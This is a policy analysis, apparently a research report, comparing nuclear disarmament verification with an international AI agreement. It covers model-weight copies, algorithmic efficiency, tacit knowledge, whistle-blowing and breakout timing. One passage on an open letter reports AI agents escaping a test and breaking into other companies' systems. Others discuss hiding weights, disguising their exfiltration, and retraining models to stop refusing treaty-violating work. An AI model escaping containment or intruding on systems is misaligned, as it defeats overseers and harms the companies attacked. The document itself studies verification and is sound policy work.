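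Dismantling the chip supply chain goes furthest. If the parties scrapped the AI chips and the factories that make them, there would be no commercial data centres to redirect, and a false alarm would be unlikely to start a race because nobody would have the chips for one. Scher and colleagues estimate that both sides might need a decade or more to rebuild. However, a hidden stock of chips would become far more valuable. Under Plan A, by contrast, Kokotajlo points out that governments can adjust the speed of the open projects to keep them ahead of a secret one.

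Dismantling the most advanced chip factories would also be the hardest measure to win support for. They make processors for phones and ordinary computers as well as for AI, so losing them would hurt people who have never paid for an AI service. Governments could keep the factories and ban only AI chips, but the factories would still be able to make those chips again.

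## Copies of model weights and gains in software efficiency

Governments can take apart warheads, scrap chips and close factories, but they have no equivalent way to get rid of software. Anyone with access to a trained model can copy the file, and nobody can make researchers forget a more efficient way to train the next one. An AI agreement would have to start from the models and methods that already exist.

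### Why nobody can prove that a model is gone

The size of a model's file is roughly its number of weights (the numbers that training adjusts) multiplied by the size of each weight. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion weights of about one byte each, so its file is about 700 gigabytes. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B has 117 billion weights, most of them compressed to about half a byte, and its file is about 60 gigabytes. American companies keep the sizes of their strongest models secret, but even a file ten times as large as DeepSeek-R1's would fit on a single hard drive.

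Inspectors can weigh and seal the several kilograms of plutonium left from a dismantled warhead, then check it again a year later. They have no such material to check after a company wipes the drives in a data centre, and an engineer could have copied the model beforehand. A stored copy gives off no radiation and needs no power, so inspectors can't find it by looking for either. The company's logs might show the transfer, unless the person who made the copy also controlled the logs.

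The plutonium in a freezer in Schelling's example would also be hard to find, but it had to come from a reactor, and inspectors can estimate a reactor's output. Nobody can make a similar estimate for copies of model weights, and anyone who keeps one copy can make more in an afternoon.

Securing model weights works better before anyone has copied them. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping weights inside a strongly secured data centre and monitoring it closely. *Introducing Plan A* describes sites where guards search people for USB drives and the outside connection is so slow that sending out the weights would take decades. For a one-terabyte file, the connection would have to run at about 10 kilobits a second, slower than most modems of the 1990s. An isolated research site could work with such a slow connection, but a site serving a million customers at once might have to send out 200 megabytes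 of text a second. At that speed, the whole file could leave in under an hour and a half if someone disguised it as ordinary replies.

It is already too late to contain many existing models, because their developers published the weights and people around the world downloaded them. According to AI Frontiers, companies often profit from making models widely available, which makes their spread even harder to prevent.

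Eliminating every nuclear weapon may be impossible, but inspectors could make progress towards it, one warhead at a time. They could never support a claim that the world had returned to having no advanced AI. An agreement can only limit what developers build next, as the MIRI draft and Plan A both do.

### What a hidden copy is worth

A secret copy of a model sounds like a secret warhead, but in most circumstances it would be worth much less.

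A copy of a model's weights can't be used without chips. Sixteen H100s, the most the MIRI draft would allow without monitoring, have about 1,280 gigabytes of memory, so they can run DeepSeek-R1. That would be enough for a small organisation. A government that wanted to run many thousands of AI researchers at once would need far more chips, so limiting chips restricts what a cheat can do with an old model as well as its ability to train a new one.

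A hidden copy also gives no lead over a rival with an equally good model. Under the MIRI draft, both countries could openly use the models they had when the agreement began. A secret duplicate would let its owner avoid monitoring, which might help in planning a cyberattack, but it would be no more capable than the original. A government could gain more by hiding a model that a company had trained but not yet released.

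Published models limit the advantage of secretly keeping a copy of a closed one. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, trailed the best closed models by about four months. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, estimated that two Chinese models were four to seven months behind on cyber tasks. If development stopped everywhere at that point, a party that had secretly kept the best released model would be only months ahead of what anyone could download. The true gap is probably somewhat wider, because companies with closed models also have unreleased ones, and developers can tune a model to do well on tests.

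Hidden copies also become outdated, but how quickly depends on the agreement. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) combined scores from 38 tests into a single scale of capability. On that scale, the best models had been improving each year by about the gap between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. A copy hidden at the start of Plan A would fall behind more slowly than that, because the plan slows progress, and under a complete freeze it would not fall behind at all.

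A hidden copy would give the largest advantage after a deep rollback. Suppose the parties agreed to delete every model trained with more than 10^24 operations. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the largest training runs at probably more than 10^26 operations, so a party that kept a model from one of those runs would have one trained with a hundred times the limit, while a rival that complied would have only models within it.

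The owner of a copied model could also use it for distillation, which means training a smaller model to imitate it. This takes much less compute than training a model from scratch. Epoch AI's newsletter essay *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the larger model's abilities with 3% of the compute. DistilBERT was tiny by today's standards, so the exact saving may not carry over to frontier models.

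Because nobody could verify the deletions, each party would expect the other to keep a copy and would have a good reason to keep its own. A rollback would therefore create the same fear of hidden weapons as eliminating all nuclear weapons, but hidden copies of a model would be much harder to find. An agreement that leaves both sides with equal models avoids most of this problem, provided those models are not too dangerous to run.

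### Estimates of algorithmic efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency is how little compute it takes to reach a given capability. Researchers usually express progress as the factor by which the required compute falls each year. At 3x a year, a model that takes 900 chips to train this year could be matched with 300 next year and 100 the year after, if each run lasts equally long. Despite the name, algorithmic efficiency also includes gains from better training data.

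Older estimates are fairly close together. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* cites Epoch AI's finding that the compute needed halves about every eight months, a gain of 2.8x a year. It also cites a guess of about 4x by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and an estimate of about 3x from a study of AI prices. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study's range of roughly 2x to 6x.

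Ho and colleagues later put the rate at about 6x. They relate a model's capability C to its training compute F with the equation

C = k log F + b.

Here k measures how much extra compute helps, and b measures the quality of the software. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for the same capability falls by a factor of exp(Δb/k). With Δb estimated at 0.297 and k at 0.168, that factor is about 6.

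The weak point is k, because separating the effect of compute from that of better software required groups of models that differed in size but shared the same methods and data. Only three such groups were available, each with four models from Meta's Llama series. One group implied 4x a year and another 20x, and the full range ran from 1x (no progress) to 50x.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) takes several scores on a widely used index of AI tests and measures how quickly the lowest compute used to reach each one fell between 2023 and 2025. The median reduction across the scores was 16x a year, and a weighted average was about 60x. These figures measure catch-up, meaning how quickly the compute needed to repeat an existing capability falls. Catch-up can be faster than progress at the frontier, because latecomers know what is possible and can train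 on the output of stronger models.

The rates for individual scores varied from about 2x to 30,000x, which suggests that a few unusual models had a large influence. A commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* suspected Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. When the author removed both, the average fell to 44x but the median stayed at 16x, and the commenter withdrew the objection. Other objections remain, including that newer models may be better tuned to the tests and that many of them spend more compute on each answer, which the method does not count. The author's overall estimate for catch-up is 20x.

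| Estimate | Basis | Central figure | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Combined test scores and three groups of Llama models | 6x a year | 1x to 50x |
| MIRI | Cheapest model to reach each score, plus earlier studies | 20x a year | 2x to 200x |
| Epoch AI | Personal judgement after a review of the evidence | 10x a year | 2x to 50x |

The Epoch AI essay calls the evidence "pretty shoddy", and its author, who worked on some of the earlier estimates, says the best guess might change from day to day. Building a treaty around any of these numbers would be unwise. But nearly all the central estimates are 3x or more, and even 3x seriously weakens a fixed limit within a few years.

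### What happens to a fixed limit

Ho and colleagues' central estimate is that if training runs stopped growing, better software would still raise capability by about 0.3 points a year, a little over half the frontier's current rate of 0.55 points.

If a capability needs 10^26 operations today, the compute required would fall over five years by a factor of 3^5 = 243 at the slower rate in the table below, and by 10^5 = 100,000 at the faster rate.

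| | Today | After five years at 3x | After five years at 10x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations needed | 10^26 | 4 × 10^23 | 10^21 |
| Status under the MIRI draft | Banned | Allowed with approval and monitoring | Allowed without either |
| Time on sixteen H100s | 400 years | 20 months | 35 hours |

The times use the same working assumptions as the earlier chip calculations. Scher and colleagues assume less precise arithmetic, which would roughly halve them.

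Gains in software efficiency are dangerous mainly because they would make a lawful training run more powerful. Reproducing today's models with less compute matters less, since the MIRI draft lets people use those models anyway. If software efficiency improves 3x a year, in five years a run just under the limit of 10^24 operations would do the work of 2.4 × 10^26 operations today, which would put it among the largest runs so far. At 10x a year, it would do the work of 10^29 operations, hundreds of times more than any known run. Someone could then build a system far beyond today's frontier without breaking the compute limit.

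The parties could lower the limits every year to compensate. If software efficiency triples each year, the allowance of sixteen unmonitored chips would have to fall to about five after one year and to less than one after three. Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to find a site with 10,000 chips fairly easily, but they think finding groups of fewer than 100 could already be quite difficult. The limits would therefore soon fall below what inspectors could detect.

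### Why past rates may not continue

These calculations assume that software keeps improving as fast as it did when companies were spending freely on research and building ever larger models. An agreement would change both conditions.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that some methods save much more compute in large training runs than in small ones. It attributes 72% of the measured gains, on a logarithmic scale, to replacing the LSTM, an older design, with the Transformer, which today's language models use. Epoch AI reports that the Transformer's advantage was about 6x at 10^15 operations and 26x at 3 × 10^16. Extending the same trend to 10^23 operations gives a total gain of more than 20,000x.

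If this is right, much of the measured progress came from using a few good ideas at increasing scale. A cap on training would prevent further gains of that kind. At 10^16 operations, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* puts ten years of software gains at perhaps 20x, less than the gain from better hardware over the same period. However, none of the paper's experiments used more than 10^18 operations, so the 20,000x figure depends on a trend holding over a further 100,000-fold increase in operations.

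Data may matter even more. Epoch AI attributes most of the improvement to better training data, including text written by other AI models, and notes that models improved in the past year without much growth in training compute. Under a compute cap, companies could still improve their data, but they could not train stronger teacher models for new models to imitate. The very fast catch-up rates would therefore probably slow as models trained with less compute approached the capabilities of the best models trained before the cap.

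Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the Transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, which is nearly two years of progress at 3x a year. They worry more about another jump like this than about steady gains, because it would give governments little warning. They also worry that a different approach to AI might need far fewer chips from the start. Both possibilities are hard to predict from past rates of progress.

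### Bomb designs also spread

Nuclear knowledge leaks too. Around 2001, the smuggling network of the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan sold Libya drawings of a working bomb. Libya could do very little with the drawings because it had not made any highly enriched uranium by the time it gave up its programme in 2003.

If the plutonium needed for a bomb had fallen threefold each year after Nagasaki, a bomb would have needed only about 25 grams by 1950. Even if designers have halved the amount over eighty years, it has fallen by less than 1% a year. A small lump of plutonium loses too many neutrons through its surface to keep a chain reaction going. Compressing the metal reduces the amount needed, but only up to a point.

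The closest nuclear parallel to algorithmic efficiency is in uranium enrichment. Gas centrifuges use around a fiftieth of the electricity of the earlier gaseous diffusion plants, which made sites such as Fordow easier to hide. But that change took decades, and the amount of nuclear material that inspectors look for stayed almost the same.

Nuclear controls can still work after a secret weapon design leaks, as long as fissile material remains under control. A leaked AI training method, however, directly reduces the number of chips that a secret project needs. This is the strongest reason for an AI agreement to restrict research as well as hardware, although nuclear agreements have worked without an international ban on physics research.

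### MIRI's proposal to restrict research

In the MIRI draft, Scher and colleagues would restrict four kinds of work:

- methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train
- ways to spread training over many unmonitored sites or to get around the compute limits
- improvements in the manufacture of AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

They include chip design partly because more efficient chips would use less electricity and make a secret data centre easier to hide.

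An international body would sort this work into controlled research, which governments would monitor, and prohibited research, which they would have to prevent. Members could not fund, host, teach or publish prohibited work. Research on specific applications such as drug discovery or climate modelling would remain unrestricted.

Scher and colleagues point to precedents in American law. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made information about atomic weapons secret by default, even if a private citizen worked it out independently. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government stop inventors from publishing or using their own inventions. Scientists have sometimes accepted limits voluntarily, as when biologists at the 1975 Asilomar conference agreed to avoid certain experiments on recombinant DNA.

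The law on secrecy by default is not fully settled. In 1979 the American government sued to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. It later dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never decided whether such secrecy violates the constitutional right to free speech. A ban on AI research would raise the same question about a much larger field, in which many of the relevant ideas are already in textbooks and public code. A ban could also hinder safety research, because studying how a model works may reveal how to improve it.

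Officials would also struggle to tell general research from specific applications. Google researchers introduced the Transformer in 2017 in a paper on machine translation, which an official could easily have classed as a specific application. The draft's wording is broad enough to cover data, but paying experts to write better exercises for a model looks like ordinary business. Epoch AI reports that Surge AI, a company that supplies training data, has had revenue of over $1 billion. Better data may be the largest source of progress, and officials who concentrated on new algorithms could miss it.

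Besides the question of how to watch researchers, enforcement has another weakness. The draft's list of approved methods would catch a company that used a forbidden discovery in a monitored training run, but a government could keep its discoveries on paper until it was ready to break out.

One precedent Scher and colleagues cite shows how such controls can fail. The United States treated encryption as a military technology and restricted its export until 1996. By then, strong encryption software had been spreading over the internet for about five years.

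In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander argues that governments could slow algorithmic progress with little sacrifice, but that stopping it completely might require measures that look authoritarian, or a general economic slowdown. Plan A therefore allows some progress, but it still restricts research more than its policy of publishing algorithms might suggest. A reply in the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A* describes the scenario as "heavily limiting algorithmic progress".

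Those who reject MIRI's research ban must either find another way to deal with falling compute requirements or accept that the agreement will last only a few years.

If progress is steady, a research ban could cause a long delay even if some researchers evaded it. If restrictions cut the rate of improvement from 10x a year to 1.5x, the compute needed for a given capability would fall about eightfold in five years instead of 100,000-fold. A model that takes 10^26 operations today would come within the 10^24 limit after about eleven years instead of two.

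It would do much less against a secret jump in software efficiency. If a state with 330,000 hidden H100s made one discovery that raised efficiency as much as the Transformer did, it could train as if it had nearly 2.4 million, and the inspectors' chip count would not have changed.

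## Nuclear weapon designers and AI researchers

A government that has hidden plutonium, or AI chips and model weights, still needs people who know how to use them. If that knowledge fades with disuse, rearmament gets slower the longer an agreement lasts. The case for expecting this with nuclear weapons is stronger than most strategists assume, but it only partly applies to AI.

### Could nuclear weapons be uninvented?

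In a 1995 article, also the last chapter of MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996), University of Edinburgh sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi challenged the common view that nobody can uninvent the bomb. They distinguish explicit knowledge, which people can write down and copy, from tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice or from someone who already has it. Most people who can ride a bicycle, for example, could not write instructions that would teach a child to do it. Drawings of a bomb can sit in an archive for centuries, but its builders' skill disappears unless they train successors. After a break of perhaps two generations, a government with the drawings would still have to reinvent much of the craft.

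The first piece of evidence is that the founders of Los Alamos, the wartime American bomb laboratory, badly underestimated the work. The basic physics was known by early 1943. The first plan for the laboratory provided for 38 scientists and assistants and five secretaries, but less than three years later the technical staff numbered about 3,000. Much of the extra work was engineering. The staff had to cast explosives without cracks or bubbles, set off many detonators at almost the same instant, and shape plutonium, which behaved much less predictably than uranium.

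MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and former members of the American weapons laboratories. By then designers had computer programs of up to a million lines, but they regarded these as approximations and were pleased if a test came within 25% of the predicted yield. Knowing which parts of a program to trust took judgement. A new designer with a good background in physics needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. One designer had tried to put all this knowledge into a classified textbook and found that he couldn't.

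The third piece of evidence is how slowly other countries copied the bomb. Klaus Fuchs, a Los Alamos physicist and spy, gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the Nagasaki design. Soviet scientists took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the original project. Britain took five, although about twenty of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos. American officials say that China gave Pakistan a proven design, which Pakistan still needed several years to master. Iraq bought suitable furnaces, presses and high-speed cameras from Western companies, but a shortage of skilled people held it back, and it had no practical design by 1991.

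This evidence shows that tacit knowledge matters, but not how long its loss would delay a bomb. Nearly all these programmes had to make fissile material as well as design a weapon, so their total length reveals little about how long the design took. Some designers who stressed judgement were also arguing against a nuclear test ban. Every other country's first test seems to have worked, which suggests that the skill may not be very hard to recreate.

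A small skill can also be quick to rediscover. *Learning to build the bomb* (Carrigan, 2007) describes how Iranian centrifuges kept destroying themselves until engineers noticed that technicians were assembling them with bare hands. A drop of sweat was enough to unbalance a machine spinning more than 60,000 times a minute. The need for gloves wasn't in any manual, but it probably took the Iranians only weeks to work out.

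The main objection to MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument is that later programmes had an easier task because their scientists knew a bomb could work. The Americans developed two fissile materials and two kinds of bomb because they were not sure which would succeed. Soviet planners knew that both had worked, so they could safely concentrate on plutonium first. MacKenzie and Spinardi accept this objection, and add that relevant skills survive in nuclear power stations and in work on conventional explosives, and that a government content with a crude bomb might need much less of the craft.

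A secret American project of the 1960s supports that last point. According to Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb*, the Livermore laboratory asked three young physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons to design one from unclassified sources. Within about three years they had an implosion design that experts thought would probably have worked. But they never had to build it, and the Soviet and British teams had most of their trouble with building.

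Dennis concludes in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article in the CIA's journal, that a lack of tacit knowledge is unlikely to stop a weapons programme but makes it slower, more expensive and more prone to early failure. That seems about right, and the delay would help a disarmament agreement by lowering the number of weapons that, on Schelling's schedule, a former nuclear power could have a month or a year after deciding to rearm. Ritchie (2023) includes the erosion of tacit knowledge among the changes that would make abolition harder to reverse, in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*.

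However, weapon designers' skills erode only if governments allow it. Schelling expected disarmed states to hold drills for rebuilding their weapons. A small team that kept running simulations and teaching recruits could preserve much of the craft, and the team would be much easier to hide than a reactor.

### Two workforces

MacKenzie and Spinardi's interviewees estimated that the United States had only fifty to seventy people with a designer's judgement in the late 1980s, and one said the number had peaked at about eighty around 1976. The designers worked at two government-funded laboratories, needed security clearances, and could not lawfully take their knowledge to another employer. If the government closed the weapons programmes, it could give inspectors a nearly complete list of the people who mattered most.

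Watching existing experts would not be enough. After 1991 the United States paid for projects to re-employ Soviet weapon scientists, fearing they would sell their skills abroad. Carrigan points out that the projects moved slowly, yet the feared exodus to countries such as Libya and North Korea never happened. States that build bombs nearly always train their own people, often by sending the first generation to civilian laboratories abroad. For example, five heads of South African laboratories had trained at Argonne, a laboratory in the United States. Carrigan therefore wants governments to watch more closely who arrives for training, not only which experts leave.

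AI researchers are far more numerous and more scattered than nuclear weapon designers. Scher and colleagues estimate that thousands or tens of thousands of people could contribute to the research they would restrict. The number who have led a very large training run must be much smaller, and those people may be the closest counterpart to the bomb designers. But they work for competing companies in several countries, and no single employer has a list of them all.

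The best-known figures on where leading AI researchers work come from MacroPolo, an American think tank, which traced a sample of authors whose papers were accepted at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. In 2022, 42% of them worked in the United States and 28% in China, compared with 59% and 11% in 2019. The share working outside their home country fell from 55% to 42%. These figures cover only people who publish, so they probably miss much of what has happened inside secretive companies since 2022. In 2025, Stanford's Hoover Institution studied DeepSeek's research papers and found that more than half of the company's researchers had never left China to study or work, while about a quarter had spent time at American institutions. China could therefore staff a secret project largely with people it had trained itself.

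Within the United States, AI researchers change employers easily. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Ilya Sutskever of the start-up Safe Superintelligence and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, all used to work at OpenAI. In 2025 Meta reportedly offered some researchers pay packages worth more than $100 million. Companies would hardly offer so much if published papers contained everything these researchers knew, so frontier AI presumably involves tacit knowledge too.

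An agreement would do little to make that knowledge fade. Under Plan A, researchers would keep working at the frontier, within the shared ceiling. Under the MIRI draft, they could still run existing models and train specialised ones, and most of those skills carry over to forbidden work. The exception is managing a training run across tens of thousands of chips, a skill people might well lose over several decades because nobody could lawfully practise it.

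AI researchers could probably relearn their skills faster than bomb designers could relearn theirs. Google researchers published the Transformer only nine years ago, so nobody has the ten years' experience with it that a weapons laboratory expects of a fully trained designer. AI researchers also get quicker feedback. They can record every step of a failed training run and try again the next day, whereas a nuclear explosion destroys nearby instruments, and seismometers in other countries may detect it.

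AI rearmament lacks one advantage of nuclear rearmament. A former nuclear power would know that its bombs could work, but nobody has built a superintelligence. A government that broke an agreement to build one would be closer to Los Alamos in 1943 than to the Soviet Union in 1945, which knew from the American bombs that such a weapon was possible. It might spend years on an approach that failed. Nobody knows how much this uncertainty would delay rearmament, and it would probably not discourage companies that have watched their models improve year after year.

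### Whether anyone would talk

Schelling thought a state could hide enough plutonium for a bomb from any inspection, and that only the fear of a whistle-blower could make it doubt it would succeed. A dispersed AI workforce that nobody can disband makes whistle-blowing more likely, because a secret AI project would probably have to recruit from it and tell many people what they were working on.

A simple model shows roughly how the chance of exposure depends on the number of people who know about a project. Suppose each of them has a one in a thousand chance of exposing it in any year, independently of the others. If n people know, the chance that someone exposes it within t years is 1 − 0.999^(nt).

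| People who know | Exposed within one year | Exposed within five years |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 63% | 99% |
| 100 | 10% | 39% |
| 20 | 2% | 10% |

The exposure rate of one in a thousand is an assumption, and it may be much too high for a secret state programme. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 convention banning biological weapons and then built a biological weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. Western governments had suspicions, but they didn't get a detailed account from an insider until 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of the programme's institutes, defected. Even if most of the staff didn't know the programme's full purpose, their rate of exposure must have been far lower than the rate in the table. Punishment also discourages people from exposing secret programmes. Mordechai Vanunu, a technician who revealed Israel's nuclear programme to a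 British newspaper in 1986, spent 18 years in prison.

Scher and Thiergart nevertheless expect whistle-blower programmes and interviews to work well for AI. They cite strong precedent and point out that an insider can speak about almost anything inspectors want to check, from how a company trains its models to how many chips a factory makes. Scher and colleagues would rely on both to enforce the research restrictions they propose.

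Under Plan A, rival companies could also report violations. A staff member at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, argues on the blog Planned Obsolescence that if companies had to open their research to one another, competitors' researchers would have both the expertise and a strong incentive to call out violations as they happened. But this covers only research that companies have opened up, so it would not expose a project that outsiders didn't know existed.

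Even commercial employees are not fully free to speak. South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections* describes an earlier letter in which current and former staff complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns outside their companies. The American and Chinese governments could cancel such clauses by law for anyone reporting a breach. They would find it harder to convince a Chinese researcher with family in Beijing, or an American with a security clearance, that it was safe to tell a foreign inspector about a state project.

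### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

The best recent evidence of what AI companies' staff think is the open letter "Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test and broken into other companies' systems. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories on the first day, all from companies building frontier models. The count reached 1,224 the next day (thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*) and 1,324 by 2 August (software blogger Simon Willison, 2026).

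The signatories wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that it is hard to predict how much this will speed up progress. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to deliberately pace automated AI development. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that they did not ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, said they do not want a pause but do want the option of one.

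Even this limited request matters for an agreement. If more than a thousand people at competing companies think the world should be able to slow AI down, inspectors could expect some of them to cooperate willingly. Some might also refuse to join a project that broke the rules. Their executives have expressed similar concerns. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said companies may have to pace development to give society time to adapt.

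But the executives' support also makes the letter weaker evidence about whistle-blowing. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed it, and both companies endorsed it. Employees who signed were publicly agreeing with their bosses, whereas a whistle-blower has to defy them, often in secret and perhaps at the risk of prison. The signatories also chose to sign, so the count does not show what their colleagues think.

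The letter reveals even less about a secret state programme. A government could exclude anyone who had signed it and recruit people who thought that falling behind a rival was the greater danger. The employers that SiliconANGLE and Nolan name are American or British companies, so the letter doesn't show what researchers think at DeepSeek or in Chinese military institutes. Chinese researchers may share the signatories' worries, but The Information reported in 2025 that DeepSeek had restricted some employees' foreign travel, and an engineer who can't leave the country has fewer safe ways to expose a state project.

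### When models do the research

Automated AI research, the letter's main subject, could change who holds the know-how. A researcher chooses a question, writes code, runs an experiment and decides what to try next. AI models already do much of the coding. According to Nolan, Anthropic said in June 2026 that its Claude models were writing the large majority of the code added to its own software.

This is Anthropic's own measure, and the company has a commercial reason to report fast progress. It also warned that the world lacked the tools to control the pace of this acceleration if it continued. The letter's statement that automated research could be close is likewise the companies' judgement of their own work.

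A model could write nearly all of a company's software while people still chose the research questions and decided which results to believe. Bomb designers relied on the same sort of judgement, and one designer was unable to put it into a textbook. It may be the last part of AI research that models take over.

If models acquire that judgement, tacit knowledge will no longer be tied to particular people. MacKenzie and Spinardi described it in 1995 as a major barrier to putting human knowledge into machines. A model that learned research through many rounds of trial and error in training might have a skill as hard to put into words as a bomb designer's. But the skill would be in the weights, so every copy would have it and it would not be lost when people retired. Iraq could buy almost everything except skilled people, and a future government in its position could make up for much of that shortage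 by running copies of a model.

Automation would also leave fewer people able to give a warning. If models let twenty people do the work of a thousand, the chance of exposure within five years in the table above falls from 99% to 10%. A government could choose those twenty for their loyalty and watch them closely. Scher and Thiergart suggest designing AI systems to refuse work that violates international agreements, which would partly make up for having fewer people who might object. They think this is probably feasible for current systems after a few years of research but may be extremely difficult for much more capable ones. A government that had the weights could also try to retrain the model to stop refusing.

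Automating research would help inspectors in one way, because an AI system doing research needs chips and electricity for every step, while a human can think about a forbidden method without any equipment. Controls on chips would therefore also limit how much secret research a government could do. The ban on certain kinds of research, now the hardest part of the MIRI draft to enforce, would become easier to enforce where inspectors can see how chips are used. But a hidden data centre would have neither inspectors nor a large human staff.

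It therefore matters a great deal whether an agreement begins before or after models can do research well. Scher and colleagues want to halt development before anyone builds a general system that can automate AI research, and they cite independent experts whose median forecasts for this run from 2028 to 2033. A halt before that point would leave the know-how mostly with people, whom inspectors can interview and who may decide to talk. After that point, both countries would already hold much of it in files they could secretly keep.

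## How much time a rival has to respond

A whistle-blower or an inspector who exposes a secret AI project helps only if other governments still have time to do something about it. An agreement can withstand a breakout if

detection time + response time < time the breakout needs to succeed.

Detection time runs from the start of the breakout until another government has convincing evidence of it. Response time is how long that government then takes to judge the evidence, decide what to do and do it. The response window is breakout time minus response time, and it is how long inspectors have to find the breakout. If a breakout takes twelve months and a response takes two, inspectors have ten months, and evidence that arrives in the eleventh is too late even though the breakout is not finished.

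Gan notes that American officials made a similar distinction in 1989, when they assessed how to verify the START treaty. They treated collecting information, judging whether a violation mattered, and having countermeasures ready in time as separate tasks.

### Nuclear conversion times

In the last stage of a nuclear breakout, a state uses chemistry and metalwork to turn nuclear material into the metal parts of a bomb. The IAEA publishes estimates of how long a state would need to do this with a given material, called "conversion times", and plans inspections around them. Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA’s Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, compares them with the agency's detection goals, the times within which inspectors aim to notice that material is missing.

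| Starting material | Conversion time | Detection goal in 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days | One month |
| The same materials as oxides or other compounds | 1–3 weeks | One month |
| The same materials in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 3–12 months | One year |

For metal, the detection goal is at least three times as long as the conversion time, so a state could finish the parts before inspectors were due to notice anything. Cochran thinks seven to ten days is a realistic conversion time, because Los Alamos made the last uranium parts of the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. He argues that even a month leaves no time for diplomacy, because the agency's staff could not finish their report in that time, let alone get it through the agency's board to the UN Security Council.

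The estimates assume that a country has working plants, tested methods and finished non-nuclear parts. Few countries have all of these today, but a former nuclear power might in a world without nuclear weapons. If it had kept some plutonium metal, inspectors would have about a week to detect that it was rearming, so other governments would have to rely on rearming too rather than preventing it from doing so.

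These times have hardly changed. The IAEA published the same conversion times in 2022 that Cochran had quoted in 2005, and its detection goals go back to proposals from 1977. The main exception is enrichment, because a centrifuge plant switched to weapon-grade uranium reaches full production within hours, while the older diffusion plants needed months.

Nuclear inspectors have done better than the table suggests, mostly because the governments they were watching started far from a bomb. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reports that inspectors repeatedly missed secret plants under the older rules, which concentrated on sites that states had declared. But each of those weapons programmes was discovered or abandoned before it produced a weapon. Building the plants took even longer than finding them. Baker knows of no major failure under the stronger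 rules that followed.

### What a pause does to the response window

Gan works out how the response window would change during an AI pause in which two countries agree to stop improving their AI systems for 36 months but continue safety research. In this scenario, the leader is six months ahead of the follower. Both keep adding chips, and their compute doubles every six months. Research speed rises with the square root of compute, so each country's research capacity (how fast it could advance if it restarted) doubles every year.

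Suppose the follower cheats on the first day. It makes progress through its own research and through diffusion, which means picking up what the leader already knows. Diffusion is fast while there is a lot to learn and fades as the gap closes, so the last stretch depends on the follower's own work. If its own research ran at a constant speed, the time it needed to catch up would be

catch-up time = ln(1 + u) / δ,

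where δ is the share of the remaining gap that diffusion closes each month, and u is the follower's initial progress from diffusion divided by its progress from its own research. With u at 3.9 and δ at 0.132, the answer is 12 months, twice the original lead. The full version lets the follower's research accelerate. There, diffusion closes 10.6% of the gap each month and provides 81% of the follower's initial progress, and catching up again takes 12 months.

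Suppose the follower obeys the agreement for a year and then cheats. Neither country has improved its systems, so the gap between them is unchanged, but the follower's research capacity has doubled. It catches up in 8.61 months. If it waits two years before cheating, it needs only 5.74 months. Nuclear inspectors would face a similar problem if the time needed to shape plutonium halved every two years.

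An inspector who compared the two countries' best systems would see no change. A fixed inspection standard would also fail without anyone noticing. A promise to find any violation within a year would be enough on the first day. But if the follower cheated at month 12 and inspectors found out ten months later, the follower would already be ahead, even though the inspectors had kept their promise.

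### The price of deterrence

A short window is less of a problem if nobody wants to cheat. Gan gives each country a payoff for each combination of choices to work out how much monitoring would remove the temptation.

| | Rival pauses | Rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| Country pauses | C = 2.5 | S = 0.6 |
| Country advances | T = 3.2 | R = 1.0 |

C is the payoff from cooperation, R from an open race, T from a breakout that the rival doesn't answer in time, and S from waiting while the rival breaks out. The numbers come from assuming that governments value survival at 1 and strategic control at another 4, which the countries split equally unless one breaks out successfully. The assumed chance of a catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Advancing subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff and pausing subtracts 0.2. Cooperation is therefore worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) −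 0.2 = 2.5, and a race 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0.

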